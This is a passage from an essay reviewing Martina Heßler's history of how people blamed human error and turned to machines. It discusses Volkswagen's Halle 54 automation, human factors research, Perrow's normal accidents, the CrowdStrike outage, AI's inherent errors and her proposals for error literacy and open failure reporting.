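Heßler criticises such defences for setting humans and machines rigidly against each other and for often placing humans at the centre, in a supposedly unique position. She extends the criticism to conservative critics of technology such as Lewis Mumford and Sigfried Giedion, who wanted to protect organic life from the machine. People who list what machines lack reverse the figure of the faulty human by making the machine the deficient one, but they still rank the two. Alan Turing mocked this attitude in the mid-twentieth century, noting how unwilling people, including intellectuals, were to admit that humanity might have rivals in intelligence.

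The criticism applies to Kasparov's "honor of humanity", but it is less convincing against the chess federations. They can hold a tournament for humans only without believing that humans play better than machines. People still run races although cars are faster, because they want to see what human runners can do. The unions also did not need a theory of human uniqueness to demand retraining and shorter hours.

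Heßler herself draws a line between humans and machines, as the people she studies did. In her chapter for Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, she describes a machine that the artist Jean Tinguely built in 1960 to destroy itself at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The machine could not reflect on whether destroying itself made sense, and Heßler argues that today's autonomous systems cannot reflect on their purposes either. She considered it obvious that machines do not think or feel in the human sense, and added that none had passed the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Within a few years, language models had passed versions of it. Her distinction is more careful than most, since she speaks of different kinds of thinking and does not call the human kind superior.

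Weizenbaum's ethical argument is the strongest on the defenders' side because it does not depend on finding something machines cannot do, so its supporters do not have to retreat each time a program improves. In the 1970s he urged people to look closely at what they hand over to machines, and he argued that computers should not perform certain tasks even if they can. Suppose a program predicts more accurately than a judge which prisoners will reoffend. A prisoner may still have a right to hear reasons and to face a person who answers for the decision. But a less accurate judge will keep some people in prison needlessly and release others who go on to do harm, so supporters of this position have to argue that the right justifies those harms.

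Heßler's book leaves aside the question of what machines can do and what people should delegate to them, though she acknowledges that it is undoubtedly very important. She had gone further in the 2019 chapter, writing that the real question is which tasks people want to leave to machines, not whether machines are autonomous in the human sense.

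## Why machines meant to remove human error brought new errors

Defenders of human uniqueness looked for things machines cannot do. In the second half of her book, Heßler asks how well machines did the jobs people had already given them. The machines often removed one kind of error but introduced another, which people then had to deal with.

### The loop in the book's title

Heßler thinks that people who use machines against human error have put themselves in a position like that of Sisyphus. In Greek myth, he must push a boulder up a hill for ever, because it rolls down again whenever he nears the top. People respond to a human limit, such as fatigue or slowness, with a machine. The machine breaks down, or it works but is too complex for its operators. Somebody then has to repair it, watch over it or add another device, which can fail too. Heßler compares mechanisation to a drug and says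 that it became a necessity.

The "engine room" in Heßler's title is a metaphor for a world in which daily life depends on machines. She argues that everyone now spends time keeping technology running, not just a few specialists working unnoticed in a cellar. She borrows Anders's word *Objekthirten*, "shepherds of objects", for people who look after faulty machines. Some of them look after implants in their own bodies, and Heßler writes that an implant's failure can be horrifying.

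### Volkswagen's Halle 54

Heßler's *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (2014) follows one attempt to replace faulty humans with machines, from the first promises to the retreat. Volkswagen opened Halle 54, a hall at its Wolfsburg plant, in 1983 to automate final assembly, the stage at which workers fit the engine, the tank and hundreds of other parts into the painted body. This stage took more staff, time and money than almost any other. In the early 1980s, carmakers worldwide had automated less than 5 per cent of it on average. Volkswagen reached 25 per cent and regarded that as a beginning.

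Volkswagen had lost production to strikes, and it complained about rising wages and the strong German mark. Its managers also believed that Japanese competitors owed their lead to robots. The annual report for 1983 said there was no alternative to automation. The company's staff magazine promised that automatic assembly would reduce or even abolish the sources of error, and said the system should work "one hundred per cent" without faults and monitor itself. Visitors who came to see it included the King and Queen of Spain, a Chinese government delegation and Russian footballers.

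A central computer controlled the assembly lines. Robots tightened screws, bent brake lines, mounted the exhaust, engine and gearbox, laid the spare wheel in the boot and closed the tailgate. But they worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, as the engineer in charge admitted, and often it did not. A robot could not reject a screw with a badly cut thread, so it drove it in anyway. The automatic monitor then registered a fault, a red lamp came on and the line stopped until a person found and removed the cause. This happened so often that production engineers called the hall *Hölle 54* ("Hell 54").

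The robots' precision also created work elsewhere in the plant. The press shop, the body shop and the paint shop now had to deliver parts with exact dimensions, and every bolt had to sit exactly where the program specified. In the hall, 85 supervisors with 18 months of extra training diagnosed faults, and 130 maintenance workers serviced and repaired the robots. Another 60 people only placed parts for the machines, a job so simple that the works council objected to it.

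Heßler attributes the stoppages to knowledge that automation left out. To automate a job, engineers have to turn what the worker does into rules. In the 1950s the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that this can never fully succeed, because people know more than they can say. The sociologist Harry Collins later objected that much of this "tacit knowledge" is only laborious to describe, and that engineers could in principle reduce even a bodily skill like cycling to rules. Heßler accepts that distinction and argues that the robots of the 1980s lacked something narrower, the ability to make decisions from experience. An assembly worker can judge whether a doubtful screw will do, or work out why a part is stuck and try something else. The robots followed fixed rules, which made them precise but unable to cope with parts that didn't fit those rules.

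Volkswagen gave up its plan to automate as much of final assembly as possible. In 1986 it observed that sensors for robots were comparatively expensive and simpler solutions needed less capital. Folker Weißgerber, who had helped design the assembly hall, said in 1993 that the attempt to perfect Taylorism had failed. Fiat had similar trouble at its highly automated Cassino plant, where stoppages kept productivity and quality below expectations.

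Critics of automation celebrated these failures as a triumph of human skill, and Heßler thinks they celebrated too much. By 1986 machines did 90 per cent of the work in Volkswagen's press shop and 80 per cent in its body shop, and the company did not reverse this automation. Even in Halle 54, machines' share of the work had risen to about 30 per cent when Heßler toured the plant in 2014. Engineers had meanwhile built robots that could detect some deviations and learn from them, so the ability she identified was one that the machines of that time lacked.

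The Volkswagen case fits Heßler's loop, with two qualifications. First, the hall employed about 4,000 people where 5,000 had worked before, so the new repair work did not cancel the saving in labour, whereas Sisyphus gains nothing from his effort. Second, Volkswagen stopped automating further when the next improvement became too expensive, which suggests that the loop is less compulsive than Heßler's comparison with a drug implies. Her sources show the company's promises and its retreat better than the daily work, and she gives no count of the stoppages. Volkswagen keeps its files closed for thirty years, and she relied mostly on published material.

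### Errors that belong to both

Researchers in the United States had started to think about human and machine errors together during the Second World War. Their field, human factors research, studies how to design machines so that people can operate them. In a well-known case, American bomber pilots sometimes pulled up the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were next to each other and looked alike. Giving each a distinctive shape helped pilots tell them apart by touch.

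Earlier engineers would have recorded the pilots' mistake as one more human inadequacy. Human factors researchers also saw humans as limited and prone to error, and Heßler stresses that they never doubted this was a problem. But they also argued that some machines had become too complicated for anyone to use safely and that engineers had to simplify them. Heßler calls these researchers advocates for human plaintiffs. She gives an example from her own daily life, an online form that let her submit an invoice only under the category "company", so its design made users like her enter false information.

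The English psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983, the year Halle 54 opened. She called it an irony of automation that the more engineers automate, the more depends on the few people who remain. Heßler adds that Volkswagen needed these people mainly to correct the robots' errors. Such workers also have to keep up skills they seldom use. In a 2018 interview with Robert Helmrich, *Society – Technology – People*, Heßler recalled that people had worried since the 1950s about what pilots would forget once an autopilot flew the plane.

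If an error depends on both the lever and its operator, engineers can prevent it by changing the lever, training the operator or giving the task to a machine. Human factors research therefore made it harder to blame the human before examining the machine, but it did not settle how much to automate.

### A new age of technological error

Heßler argues that a new age of technological error began in the 1970s and 1980s, when software and large, complex systems spread. Machines had failed before. Boilers, for example, exploded throughout the nineteenth century. But she claims that failure then became a normal condition of technology, which people can limit but never remove.

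She told Scharf that the sociologist Charles Perrow had shown in 1984 why large systems are prone to fail. His book *Normal Accidents* dealt with nuclear power stations, chemical plants and other systems whose parts affect each other in ways nobody fully foresees. A stuck valve, a misleading gauge and a reasonable decision by an operator may each be harmless alone but can cause an accident together. If the parts are also tightly linked, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Adding a safety device does not always help, because it is one more part that can interact with the others.

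Software makes errors harder to see. When something went wrong in Halle 54, a red lamp came on and the line stopped. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, an administrative system wrongly listed 1,440 vacant teaching posts as filled, and for a long time nobody noticed. Heßler points out that even a program's developers sometimes do not know what went wrong, as people had already observed in the 1970s.

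Software errors can also have far-reaching effects. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and brought airports and hospitals to a halt. This closely fits Heßler's loop, because organisations had installed the software to protect their computers. CrowdStrike promised that such an outage would never happen again. Heßler thinks no company can keep that promise, and that CrowdStrike should have explained how manufacturers and users can prepare for the next failure.

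Heßler nonetheless told Scharf that engineers have developed countless ways of keeping imperfect technology reliable and that, overall, people manage it quite well. She is less sure how much people learn from living with faulty devices. She told Scharf that she agreed with the media scholar Lisa Nakamura that users have become experts in malfunction. But in *Expert:innen des Nichtfunktionierens?*, the announcement of a lecture in Bern, Heßler (2025) maintains that the new age has produced less expertise than new forms of not knowing and not understanding, among developers as well as users. Both can be true, since someone who knows that restarting a computer helps may not know why. A conference planned at TU Darmstadt for March 2027 will address whether technological failure is a nuisance, a source of new expertise or the new normal.

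### What AI changes

For most of the history Heßler describes, the ideal machine was a mechanical device that did the same thing every time. Its designers specified what it should do, so an error meant the machine had departed from the specification, and a technician could look for the broken part. Heßler argues that AI no longer fits this image. A language model, for instance, learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and builds an answer piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. The same process produces true and false answers, so a false answer does not mean anything has broken. Heßler told Scharf that such errors are inherent in the system.

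Nobody can therefore reliably predict what an AI system will do in a new case. People also cannot always recognise its errors, because a false answer may read as well as a true one. Heßler adds that people must discuss again what counts as a technological error. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions, and the program prefers men because the company did. The program has correctly reproduced the pattern in its data, but it is unfair to the women who applied. Whether this is an error depends on whether people judge the program by how well it matches the data or by how fair it is.

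An imagined example, not one of Heßler's, helps show how far her claims reach. Suppose an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. The checking program is a machine of the old, rule-bound kind, and it rejects any proof with a faulty step, so nobody has to predict how the AI system will work or find its mistakes by eye. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove.

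Most work has no such checker. If the same system writes a report on a company's problems, no fixed rule can determine whether it picked the important ones. Someone who knows the company has to read and judge the report, which takes time, and omissions can be hard to notice when the text is fluent.

When a machine can check the answer against an exact standard, unpredictability therefore matters less than Heßler implies. Her claim that errors are hard to recognise applies better to work like the report, where the main standard is the judgement of experienced people.

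### What Heßler recommends

Heßler wants people to acquire what she calls error literacy. In the interview with Scharf, she describes this as understanding what kinds of error a technology produces, where they come from and how AI works statistically. It includes judging which errors matter, since many have no consequences. She likes the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea of a Museum of Accidents, not yet built, where visitors would learn which failures each technology produces, from railway crashes to nuclear incidents.

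Heßler thinks designers should let users see that they are dealing with a machine and that it has limits, rather than trying only to make technology as simple and pleasant as possible. She objects to autonomous delivery vehicles with blinking cartoon eyes, and she thinks a small note asking ChatGPT's users to double-check everything is not enough. An indicator light can show where a vehicle is about to turn without suggesting that it sees like a person. Showing a chatbot's limits is harder. If neither the program nor its designers can detect which answers are false, the designers can only warn users about the kinds of question it often gets wrong.

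Heßler also calls on companies and authorities to report failures openly, because the public rarely learns how software errors happen. A company that reports its failures may lose customers to a competitor that still promises perfection, so openness probably needs legal requirements or pressure from buyers. Heßler acknowledges that her advice conflicts with advertising but does not say how to resolve the conflict.

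Heßler's most far-reaching suggestion is to leave Sisyphus's stone where it is. People build technologies and then need more technologies to control them. She proposes that they pause and consider a simpler device or a solution without technology. Volkswagen did something similar when it chose cheaper solutions over better sensors, but Heßler also wants people to ask whether they need the machine at all.

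### From the history to the advice

The first reactions to the book were friendly. The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis called it a "crucial call" to keep asking what ever-smarter machines are for. *Is Digital Better?*, the Goethe-Institut's review of two nominated books, praised the book's historical depth and found the passages on AI especially important. It also quoted Heßler's conciliatory ending, in which neither humans nor machines are perfect but together they can cope with a complex world, so "it's 'okay'".

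That ending is hard to reconcile with an endless spiral. If people and machines cope, the benefits of the machines may simply justify the extra work of maintenance. The history of what people said about machines cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the work. That would require measuring whether a machine saves more time and money than it takes, and prevents more injuries than it causes, which Heßler does not set out to do.

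The explanation should also give more weight to money. Complexity makes failures likely, but a company that cuts testing or maintenance will have more of them with the same technology. At Volkswagen, the price of sensors helped determine how far automation went. Heßler told Helmrich in an interview years before the book that she avoids speaking of economic "drivers" because modern societies are too interconnected for anyone to pick out a single cause. That is a good reason not to explain everything by profit, but an account of a faulty system should still include who saved money on it.

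Her recommendations depend on the history to different degrees. The case for error literacy and open reporting needs little more than the evidence that machines keep failing and the modest assumption that people should know about risks that affect them. Leaving the stone requires a judgement about what people should give up. A hospital that returns to paper records no longer has to fear a software outage, but its staff may misread handwriting or learn of a patient's allergy too late. Heßler gave another reason for restraint in 2018, when she said that the debate about digital technology ignored its enormous consumption of energy and resources. This environmental argument would apply even to machines that never failed.

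In the same interview she asked what people want to leave to machines, a question she repeated in 2019. She does not think keeping a human formally in charge is enough, because a person who cannot understand a machine's decision only appears to be making it. She proposed local citizens' forums like those that had discussed gene technology and nanotechnology. A forum on hospital records could learn from Halle 54 to ask who will deal with the faults. It would still have to decide how much privacy or staff time to give up for fewer mistakes.
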